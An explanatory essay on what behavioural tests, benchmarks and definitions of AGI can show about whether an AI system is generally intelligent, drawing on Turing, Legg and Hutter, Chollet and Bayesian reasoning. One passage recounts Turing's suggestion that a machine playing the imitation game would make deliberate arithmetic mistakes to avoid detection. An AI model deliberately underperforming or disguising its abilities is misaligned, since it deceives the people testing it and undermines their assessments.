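# Judging from behavioural tests whether an AI system has general intelligence

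## What a behavioural test can show about a machine's intelligence

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does well on many tests, some people conclude that it has general intelligence, meaning competence across a broad and open-ended range of cognitive tasks. A machine with general intelligence is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others conclude from the same results only that the system can do the tasks in the tests, or that it had encountered very similar ones before.

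Nearly all tests of general intelligence in AI systems are behavioural, meaning that they judge a system only by how it responds to set tasks and don't examine its internal workings. School examinations and job trials are also behavioural tests. The results of such tests show how the system performed on particular tasks, at a particular time, while it was being observed, but a claim of general intelligence also covers tasks that nobody has set yet.

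### Performance and capability

The British driving test has the same gap on a smaller scale, because the examiner judges from a sample of roads whether a candidate can drive on all of them. According to the government's guidance page, *What happens during the test*, a candidate drives for around 40 minutes in various road and traffic conditions, but not on motorways. The examiner asks for one of three reversing exercises and may ask for an emergency stop. Candidates cannot check the route in advance because routes are not published. A candidate who passes may start driving straight away, including at night, in snow and on motorways.

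A 40-minute driving test shows a candidate's performance, which is what a person or system does on a given occasion under given conditions. Capability is what they can do across a range of conditions. Observers can't see capability directly, so they have to infer it from performance. They may underrate a good driver who stalls from nerves, or overrate a poor one who gets an easy route on a quiet morning.

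Cognitive scientists draw much the same distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work of 1965 and applies it to large language models, the text-producing systems behind most current chatbots. One of its examples is the false-belief test, in which a child has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. A child may fail because she does not understand the wording of the question. A language model may fail for equally unrelated reasons, such as the format of the prompt or a restriction on the form of the answer. A base model, which has learnt to continue text but not to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. A single failure or success therefore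 does not establish whether a capacity is present.

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the criterion, which is the quality the evaluator cares about, from the metric, which is the mathematical function that turns answers into a number. For example, the criterion might be sound legal reasoning and the metric the share of multiple-choice answers that match a key. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the goal. Carro and colleagues also want evaluators to specify what they tested, including the system's version, its settings, the tools it had and how much computation it could use. A score describes a system in a particular configuration,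 so a claim about capability has to state which configurations it covers.

Inferring general intelligence from test scores takes two steps. The first is to infer from performance that the system has a capability of the kind tested, as when an examiner infers from a 40-minute driving test that someone can drive. The second is to infer from the tested capabilities that the system is competent at cognitive tasks in general, including kinds of task that no test contained. A driving examiner makes only the first inference, and does not conclude that someone who can drive a car can also fly an aeroplane.

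Even the driving examiner's modest inference relies on the common knowledge that someone who can handle a roundabout one day can nearly always handle one the next. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) identify a similar assumption behind human intelligence tests, that the person taking the test is not simply a collection of specialised algorithms for answering IQ questions. They write that this is obviously true of a human, or even an ape, but may not be true of a computer.

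### Deduction and induction

An argument offers premises as grounds for a conclusion. In a deductive inference, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive inference they make it more or less probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives an example of each. The deductive example is that Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The inductive example is that most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. Both premises could be true even if Socrates doesn't eat olives.

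Philosophers call a deductive argument valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and they call an inductive argument strong if its premises make its conclusion likely. Unlike validity, strength comes in degrees and can change with new information. For example, if most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is Greek, he probably eats olives. Someone who then sees him send back a bowl of them should think this less likely, even though it remains true that most Greeks eat olives.

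Philosophers disagree about where the line between deductive and inductive arguments falls. Some textbooks define the difference by the intentions of the person arguing, so the same words could be a deductive argument from one speaker and an inductive one from another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article recommends dropping the two categories and asking how well any argument's premises support its conclusion. The dispute matters little to someone judging test results, who needs to know the degree of support in any case.

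A driving examiner reasons by induction that a candidate who drove safely on the test roads will probably drive safely on others. The strength of that inference depends a good deal on how many roads the test covered and how closely they resembled the rest. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computing, complained that people had neglected this when they declared that machines would never be able to do one thing or another. They had seen thousands of machines, each with a very limited purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared them with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A narrow sample can just as easily lead people to overestimate machines as to underestimate them.

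### Turing's imitation game

The same paper contains the best-known behavioural test of machine intelligence. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" Settling it by the common meaning of the words would amount to holding an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, and elsewhere in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He proposed to replace it with a question about a game.

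In its first form, the game has three human players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions them to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can also claim to be the woman. Both answer in typescript, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the original question with whether the interrogator will now decide wrongly as often as when the players were a man and a woman. Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part. Most people now know a simpler version of the game, also given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and has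 to say which is the machine.

The typed answers do more than hide voices. They separate intellectual from physical capacities, so that a machine does not lose marks for its looks, any more than a man should for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions and answers can also bring in almost any field of human endeavour. Turing's specimen questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers, and a move in a chess endgame. (The specimen answer to the sum arrives after about 30 seconds and is out by a hundred. A machine programmed for the game, Turing remarks later on, would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would give it away.)

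Turing considered it a very strong objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so could lose the game. He replied that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine can play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains that success is supposed to give good grounds for attributing intelligence, but that Turing never claimed a thing must be able to succeed to be intelligent.

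The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already play the imitation game, without the second player, when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his invented example, the interrogator suggests putting "a winter's day" into a line of the candidate's sonnet. The candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so prepared replies are much less useful than they would be on a benchmark with a fixed list of questions and no follow-up.

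Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would pick correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these figures belong to the prediction and that anyone who runs the test can adjust them, though people often treat them as the pass mark. Turing did not specify a number of trials, but it would take a fairly large number to find out how an average interrogator fares. The Encyclopedia article objects to the 2014 claim that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed, because the trial was too small to support a conclusion about interrogators in general.

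Turing wanted to know whether any imaginable digital computer could do well in the game, and set aside how the computers of 1950 would do. People now ask about existing AI systems, and a claim that one of them is generally intelligent needs evidence about that system. Readers of Turing have also disagreed about whether success in the game would define thinking or only be evidence of it. This disagreement extends to most intelligence tests, because they consider only external behaviour and, as Legg and Hutter observe, any such test is open to the objection that an unintelligent machine could in principle pass it.

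### Why the judgment matters

Legg and Hutter argue that a scientific field builds its theories, and gauges its practical advances, on its definitions and methods of measurement. Governments have begun to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces a provision in which the US Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to make policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", without defining that term. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee existed. The EU's AI Act avoids the term AGI, but its definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes, requires "significant generality" and competence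 at a wide range of distinct tasks. In business, large sums have depended on whether AGI had been achieved. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a clause under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration of AGI, and a revenue-sharing agreement would have lasted until the panel did so. OpenAI (2026) then announced an amendment that made its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. The public argument continued in September 2026, when executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI was here, referring to OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. One objection was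 that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

### The order of the steps

Anyone making or checking a judgment that an AI system is generally intelligent does best to first clarify what is being claimed, because "generally intelligent" has several meanings and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. The next step is to work out how a test result would bear on the claim and what else would have to be true for the result to count. One can then choose tests that suit the claim and run them under conditions that are fair to both the system and any people it is compared with.

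A good score needs an explanation. The system may have general intelligence, or it may have seen the questions in training or succeeded in some other way that doesn't require general intelligence. If those rival explanations fail, one still has to work out how far the result extends beyond the tested tasks, and whether high scores on many tests reflect one general ability or a collection of separate ones. Only then can one judge whether the evidence is enough to conclude that the system has general intelligence, and people who accept the same results can still disagree about that. The claims about GPT-6 Astra are a test case for these steps.

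## Stating which kind of general intelligence is claimed

Two people can agree on everything an AI system has done and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Musser reported such a disagreement in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks even today's models fall short, because a truly intelligent system would have read far less and learnt more from it. More test scores would not settle the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is judging breadth and Bach is judging how efficiently the systems learn.

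Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. There was no verdict under the economic family because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry little weight today. The large differences between verdicts based on the same evidence are more informative.

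*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues on logical grounds that a claim of AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. The proof considers a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes a test made up only of the first task and fails one made up only of the second. Nobody would call a test with one task general, but when a test mixes tasks the system does well with tasks it does badly, the score still depends on their proportions.

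### Reward across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They first defined it informally as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed that definition mathematically.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. For example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess. The agent's universal intelligence is

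$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score. The symbol $\mu$ stands for one environment, and $E$ for the set of all environments that a computer program could specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sign $\sum$ means that the results for every environment in $E$ are added together.

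The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

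Under this definition, failing to pick up simple patterns lowers a system's score much more than excelling at one complicated task raises it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded.

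Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding $K(\mu)$ means showing that no shorter program describes the environment. That would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever. A practical test could only estimate the score from a finite sample of environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they offer a definition, not a test. Program length also depends on the machine that runs the programs, and a different choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they don't prove it. The definition has no pass mark, so anyone who used it to call a system "generally intelligent" would have to add one.

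### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single absolute scale. Humans are the usual model of general intelligence, though their abilities are quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence has to name a range of tasks, and that for now the only range we can sensibly assess is the one that matters to humans.

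Chollet also objects to measuring skill, because developers who know the task in advance can build in the knowledge it needs or supply unlimited training data, and so give a system as much skill as they like. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice). He measures this difficulty by program length, starting from the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. The difficulty is how much one would have to add to that program to get one that does well enough on the test, as a fraction of the second program's length.

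Under Chollet's definition, a high score reached through enormous amounts of practice is weak evidence of intelligence, and slow learning of an unfamiliar task is direct evidence against it. This makes the definition hard to apply in a behavioural test, because a fast learner and a slow one with a thousand times the practice could give the same answers. Testers need either to know how a system was trained or to set tasks so unfamiliar that the system has to learn them during the test. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use the second approach. He doesn't present his definition as the only correct one, and says he wants it to be useful for research.

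### Performance and breadth as separate scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, places systems on a grid that separates performance from generality. Performance is divided into the levels below, and generality is either "narrow" or "general". The grid can therefore record that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and, separately, that it is useless for anything else.

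| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

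A system earns a level in the general column only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and left the higher general levels empty. They rate a system on what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

Other definitions of AGI fall at very different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, level 2 to several well-known academic definitions, and level 4 to OpenAI's definition. Someone who says "AGI" without giving a level could mean any of these.

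Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. This is hard to reconcile with a standard of "most tasks", under which a system can fail a few tasks and still qualify. Their split between narrow and general is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in levels instead.

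### Valuable work and human cognitive tasks

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a tester would measure performance at paid work rather than on puzzles. A system that only equals human workers does not qualify, nor does one that needs constant supervision. Failure at tasks nobody pays for does not count against a system, which is why Morris and colleagues doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence.

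OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. Much paid work is physical, and a system without a body can't do it. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include such work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. "Most" could also refer to occupations, working hours or wages, and a system might pass by one of these measures and fail by another.

In another common definition, which has no economic criterion, an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Shane Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in this sense. Some versions require almost all such tasks and others require most. A system that fails at a tenth of them would easily meet the second standard but not a strict reading of the first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, starts from a list of the important aspects of human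 cognition, each of which an AGI should be able to match. A system could then fail because of a single serious weakness, such as poor memory, however many tasks it could do.

### Which human?

Most of these definitions compare the system with "a human", but they differ on which human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult. A stricter definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans". Majumdar objects that "human" has no fixed meaning as a standard, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they can use.

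The choice of human standard can matter more than it seems to. A typical adult can't translate Portuguese, prepare company accounts or diagnose a skin disease. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is measured against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 50th percentile on each of these tasks would be a middling translator, accountant and dermatologist, and hardly anyone is all three. Even "Competent AGI" therefore requires a system to match the combined skills of many people. Matching the best expert in each field would be harder still, and if general intelligence required it, no human would qualify, because no individual has ever come close.

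### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop asking about intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of it: generality, that a system should do well across many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent the rest; and realism, that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They would keep only generality, which they define as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from a stated distribution.

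To show that the first doesn't depend on the others, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains the robot for all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but the sports make incompatible demands and no such quantity captures them. The example shows that someone can aim at breadth without believing in an underlying ability, but it can't show that no such ability exists, because the incompatibility is an assumption of the example.

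Models that scored higher on the ARC-AGI benchmarks did not reliably score higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on several practical tasks. This is a good reason not to use puzzle scores to predict usefulness. It is weaker evidence against intelligence as such, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on quite different tasks. They also measure how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty, and call a model more general when the cluster is tighter. By their formula, a model that solves only the easiest tasks would count as more general than one that solves everything up to a high level of difficulty, so the measure needs to be reported alongside the model's ability.

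Their proposal is useful to a buyer who wants to know how a model will do on a known mix of work, but less useful for predicting how it will do on unfamiliar kinds of task. If a common ability underlay the model's performance across tasks, that would be a reason to expect success on unfamiliar ones too. Psychologists have looked for such an ability in people by studying the correlations among their test scores. Without one, a model's average score on one mix of tasks is little evidence of how it will do on a different mix.

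### One invented system under each definition

Suppose a company releases a system called Larch. It solves mathematical problems that no human can solve, and never does worse than a median mathematician. In ordinary office work, it matches the median experienced worker on 80 per cent of tasks and seldom does better. When it controls a robot arm, it manages only 10 per cent of everyday physical tasks. It needs 500 hours of practice to learn new games that most adults learn in two, and after two hours it plays only 20 per cent of them adequately.

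| Definition | What decides the matter | Verdict on Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Slow learning probably loses reward in many simple environments, and mathematics adds little | An incomputable score with no pass mark |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | 500 hours of practice against two | Low, for any range of tasks that gives much weight to new games |
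| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median office work, but poor learning of new skills | Superhuman in mathematics, and "Competent AGI" only if weak learning doesn't disqualify it |
| OpenAI's charter | Larch equals office workers but does not outperform them | Not AGI |
| Almost all cognitive tasks of a typical adult | Learning a new game is such a task | Probably not AGI |
| All cognitive tasks, against the best expert in each | Office work is only average | Not AGI |

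Larch's clumsiness matters only under OpenAI's definition, and only if "economically valuable work" includes manual work. Its mathematical ability would get the most publicity, but isn't enough on its own for a favourable verdict in any row. Under Chollet's definition, it might not even be evidence of intelligence until someone found out how much mathematics Larch had trained on.

Dhar and colleagues would report an average success rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If the four kinds of task are equally common, Larch succeeds on 52.5 per cent of tasks. If office work makes up 70 per cent of tasks and the other three kinds 10 per cent each, the figure rises to 69 per cent, even though Larch has not changed.

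An uneven profile like this one also makes a single ranking misleading. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system may fail at seemingly obvious tasks and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability. On this view, neither Larch's poor play at a children's game nor its ability to prove theorems is enough to settle whether it is generally intelligent.

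### A testable claim

"Larch is AGI" leaves all these choices to the listener. A claim that a tester could check would read more like this:

> Larch 2.1, with a web browser, a code editor and no human help, can do at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks that adults in Britain do at work, in education and at home, including learning unfamiliar games and software. Tasks count in proportion to how often people do them. On each, Larch does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, takes no longer than that person would, and costs no more than £50.

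The claim specifies the version of the system, the people it competes with, the range of tasks and the conditions. A critic could object to any of these, or argue that general intelligence requires more than median performance, but the critic and the company would at least be arguing about the same thing. If a tester drew 200 tasks at random from that range and Larch reached the standard on 140, the result would count strongly against the claim. A video of Larch dropping a cup would be irrelevant, because the claim covers only non-physical tasks.

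## How a test result supports the claim: deduction, induction and probability

Before the test, a tester works out what Larch should do if the claim about it is true. This reasoning can be deductive. Afterwards, the tester infers from what Larch did whether the claim is true. That inference is inductive, so even an excellent score only makes the claim more probable.

### From the claim to a prediction

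The claim is that Larch can do at least 90 per cent of the tasks in a stated range. Suppose the tester draws 200 tasks at random from that range and sets the pass mark at 170. If the claim is true, Larch should complete about 180 or more, and its chance of reaching 170 is at least about 99 per cent.

This prediction follows from the claim only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are further premises that connect a hypothesis to something the tester can observe. Here, the tester has to assume that the draw was random, the instructions were clear, Larch's web browser worked, and the markers could recognise good work. Anyone who accepts the claim and all these assumptions has to accept the prediction too, because it follows from them by arithmetic.

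Suppose Larch then scores 183. It is tempting to argue as follows:

> If Larch is generally intelligent, it will pass. Larch passed. Therefore, Larch is generally intelligent.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The same form of argument would prove that everyone who passes a driving test is a rally champion, since a rally champion would pass it.

Changing the first premise to "only a generally intelligent system could pass" makes the argument valid, but the conclusion then depends on the new premise, which Larch's score does not support. Philosophers have argued about this premise in connection with Turing's imitation game. The usual objection, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an imaginary machine that finds every reply in an enormous lookup table. If such a machine is conceivable and isn't intelligent, passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.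 A weaker premise is that the laws of nature prevent anything unintelligent from passing. The Encyclopedia article argues that showing nobody could build the table would not establish this premise, because it would not rule out every other way of merely simulating intelligence.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes an apparent conflict in attitudes to the Turing Test. Most philosophers think the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full version, refusing to call it intelligent would look like mere "orneriness". The conflict largely disappears if a pass is very strong evidence of intelligence rather than proof of it.

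### What a failure refutes

Now suppose Larch scores 140. If the claim and the assumptions were all true, the chance of a score that low would be less than one in a billion, so at least one of them is almost certainly false, but the score doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a group of them.

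In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets, and in 1846 found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they again looked for an unknown planet. There wasn't one, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

Larch's developers could likewise blame the browser for the low score. Because of the Duhem problem, logic alone can't refute them, but the tester can check the browser. If the browser crashed during 45 of the 60 failed tasks, the tester can repair it and set comparable tasks. If Larch then completes nearly all of them, the original score was poor evidence against the claim. If Larch still fails most of them, the developers need another excuse, and each new excuse should make the tester more suspicious.

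These checks require detailed records. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that pass-or-fail labels in safety evaluations don't show the reason for a failure, which could be a limit on the system's capability, conflicting instructions or an erratic judge. A score of 140 alone doesn't show the reasons for failures either.

Auxiliary assumptions also matter when a system passes. For example, the tester needs to assume that the questions were new to Larch in order to predict that it would fail if it lacked general intelligence. The prediction that a generally intelligent Larch would pass doesn't need this assumption, since such a system should pass whether or not it had seen the questions. If it is doubtful that Larch would fail without general intelligence, a pass is weak evidence, however confidently the tester expected a generally intelligent system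 to pass.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two predictions. It is easiest to use with odds. If the probability that a hypothesis is true is 0.75, the odds on it are 3 to 1, because it is three times as likely to be true as false. The rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

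Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the system is generally intelligent, $E$ is the test result, and $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true. The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the test. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, and the second is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

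Suppose that before a test, a tester gives a probability of 0.5 (the prior probability) that a system is generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system would pass with probability 0.9, and any other system with probability 0.3. A pass multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so they rise from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A failure has probability 0.1 if the system is generally intelligent and 0.7 if it isn't, so the Bayes factor is 1/7 and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

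The same calculation can be done by counting 200 imaginary systems, of which 100 are generally intelligent. Ninety of the generally intelligent systems pass the test, and so do 30 of the others. So 90 of the 120 systems that pass are generally intelligent (75 per cent), as are 10 of the 80 that fail (12.5 per cent).

With these numbers, a failure changes the tester's opinion more than a pass does, because generally intelligent systems rarely fail this test, while systems without general intelligence pass it fairly often. By the same calculation, anyone who would treat a pass as support for the hypothesis has to treat a failure as evidence against it, so a developer who would have explained away any failure can't claim much support from a pass.

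The 0.9 and 0.3 are invented. In real cases the second number is usually harder to estimate, because it is an average over all the ways a system could lack general intelligence, including some that nobody has thought of. If systems without general intelligence would pass with probability 0.6, a pass raises the probability of general intelligence only from 0.5 to 0.6. If they would pass with probability 0.03, the same pass raises it to about 0.97. A tester can therefore learn more by making a test harder to pass without general intelligence than by collecting more passes on an easy one. The result also depends on the prior, which people disagree about. For someone who started at 0.1, the original pass would raise the probability only to 0.25.

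### Second passes

How much passing a second test adds to the evidence depends on whether the result is independent of the first. Two results are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the system is generally intelligent, learning the first result does not help us predict the second.

| Results, starting from 0.5 | Bayes factor of the latest result | Probability of general intelligence |
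|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 1/7 | 0.125 |
| A pass, then an independent pass | 3 | 0.90 |
| A pass, then an independent failure | 1/7 | 0.30 |
| A pass, then a pass that merely repeats it | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row applies if the tester repeats the same questions to a system that always answers them the same way. After passing once, such a system is certain to pass again whether or not it is generally intelligent, so the second pass has a Bayes factor of 1 and doesn't change the probability.

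Most real cases fall between full independence and mere repetition. Reynolds warns that studies may seem to support a claim independently when they share data or use closely related models. Suppose that a fifth of the systems without general intelligence have trained on material that covers every test in a series, and so pass them all. The other four-fifths pass each test by luck one time in eight. The chance that a system without general intelligence passes the first test is still 0.3, so one pass still gives 0.75. But a second pass now gives only 0.79, compared with 0.90 if the tests were independent. A third lowers the probability slightly, to 0.78, because generally intelligent systems sometimes fail and those trained on the covering material never do. However many tests in this series a system passes, the probability never reaches 0.8. Raising it further would require a test that the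 training material doesn't cover.

Much the same applies to the imitation game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what should affect the strength of the evidence: how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human player are, and how many independent sessions there are, especially if the people change between them. Turing never specified how much any level of success should raise our confidence. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might succeed by luck. The article replies that enough long sessions against different skilled people make the chance of a lucky success as small as one likes. This answers his objection well, but more sessions don't help if the machine has a trick that works on every interrogator.

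### Goodman's riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem with induction that more observations of the same kind can't solve. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for an emerald that is either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But an emerald first examined after that date will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is true.

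Reynolds applies the riddle to benchmarks. Suppose a system does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. It might be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions when given the texts, or only at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scores, but they lead to different predictions about how well the system will do when a lawyer asks it to search for the current law, compare what it finds and write a memo with citations. Another thousand questions of the original kind might not show which description is right.

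A series of passes may fit both the hypothesis that the system is generally able and the hypothesis that it is able only on tasks of this form. If each hypothesis gives the system a 0.9 chance of passing the next test of that form, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and another pass leaves their relative odds unchanged. A test of a different form could distinguish them. If a generally able system would pass it with probability 0.9 and a narrowly able one with probability 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by nine.

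Testing more subjects doesn't necessarily solve the problem. We would expect a generally able system to pass tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning. Reynolds notes that a system could also pass them if it depends on familiar interfaces, short tasks or problems that stay the same while it works on them. Testers who suspect that one of these conditions explains the success have to change it and see whether the system still succeeds.

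Goodman answered that we should prefer words like "green" because people have a long record of using them successfully in predictions. That works well for emeralds but less well for AI, because the record of success for "generally able" comes largely from predictions about people and may not carry over to machines. Narrow ability is also common in machines, as Deep Blue showed, whereas nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue. Reynolds asks evaluators to state which extension they are making and what evidence supports it, but doesn't offer a single rule for choosing between such hypotheses.

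### What a pass in the imitation game would be evidence of

Some readers of Turing take "intelligent" to mean able to succeed in the imitation game, so they don't count success as evidence of intelligence. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objects that this definition makes the test infallible. Anyone who runs the test needs to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, and whether one that failed did so for some reason other than a lack of intelligence, but under this definition both questions would be absurd.

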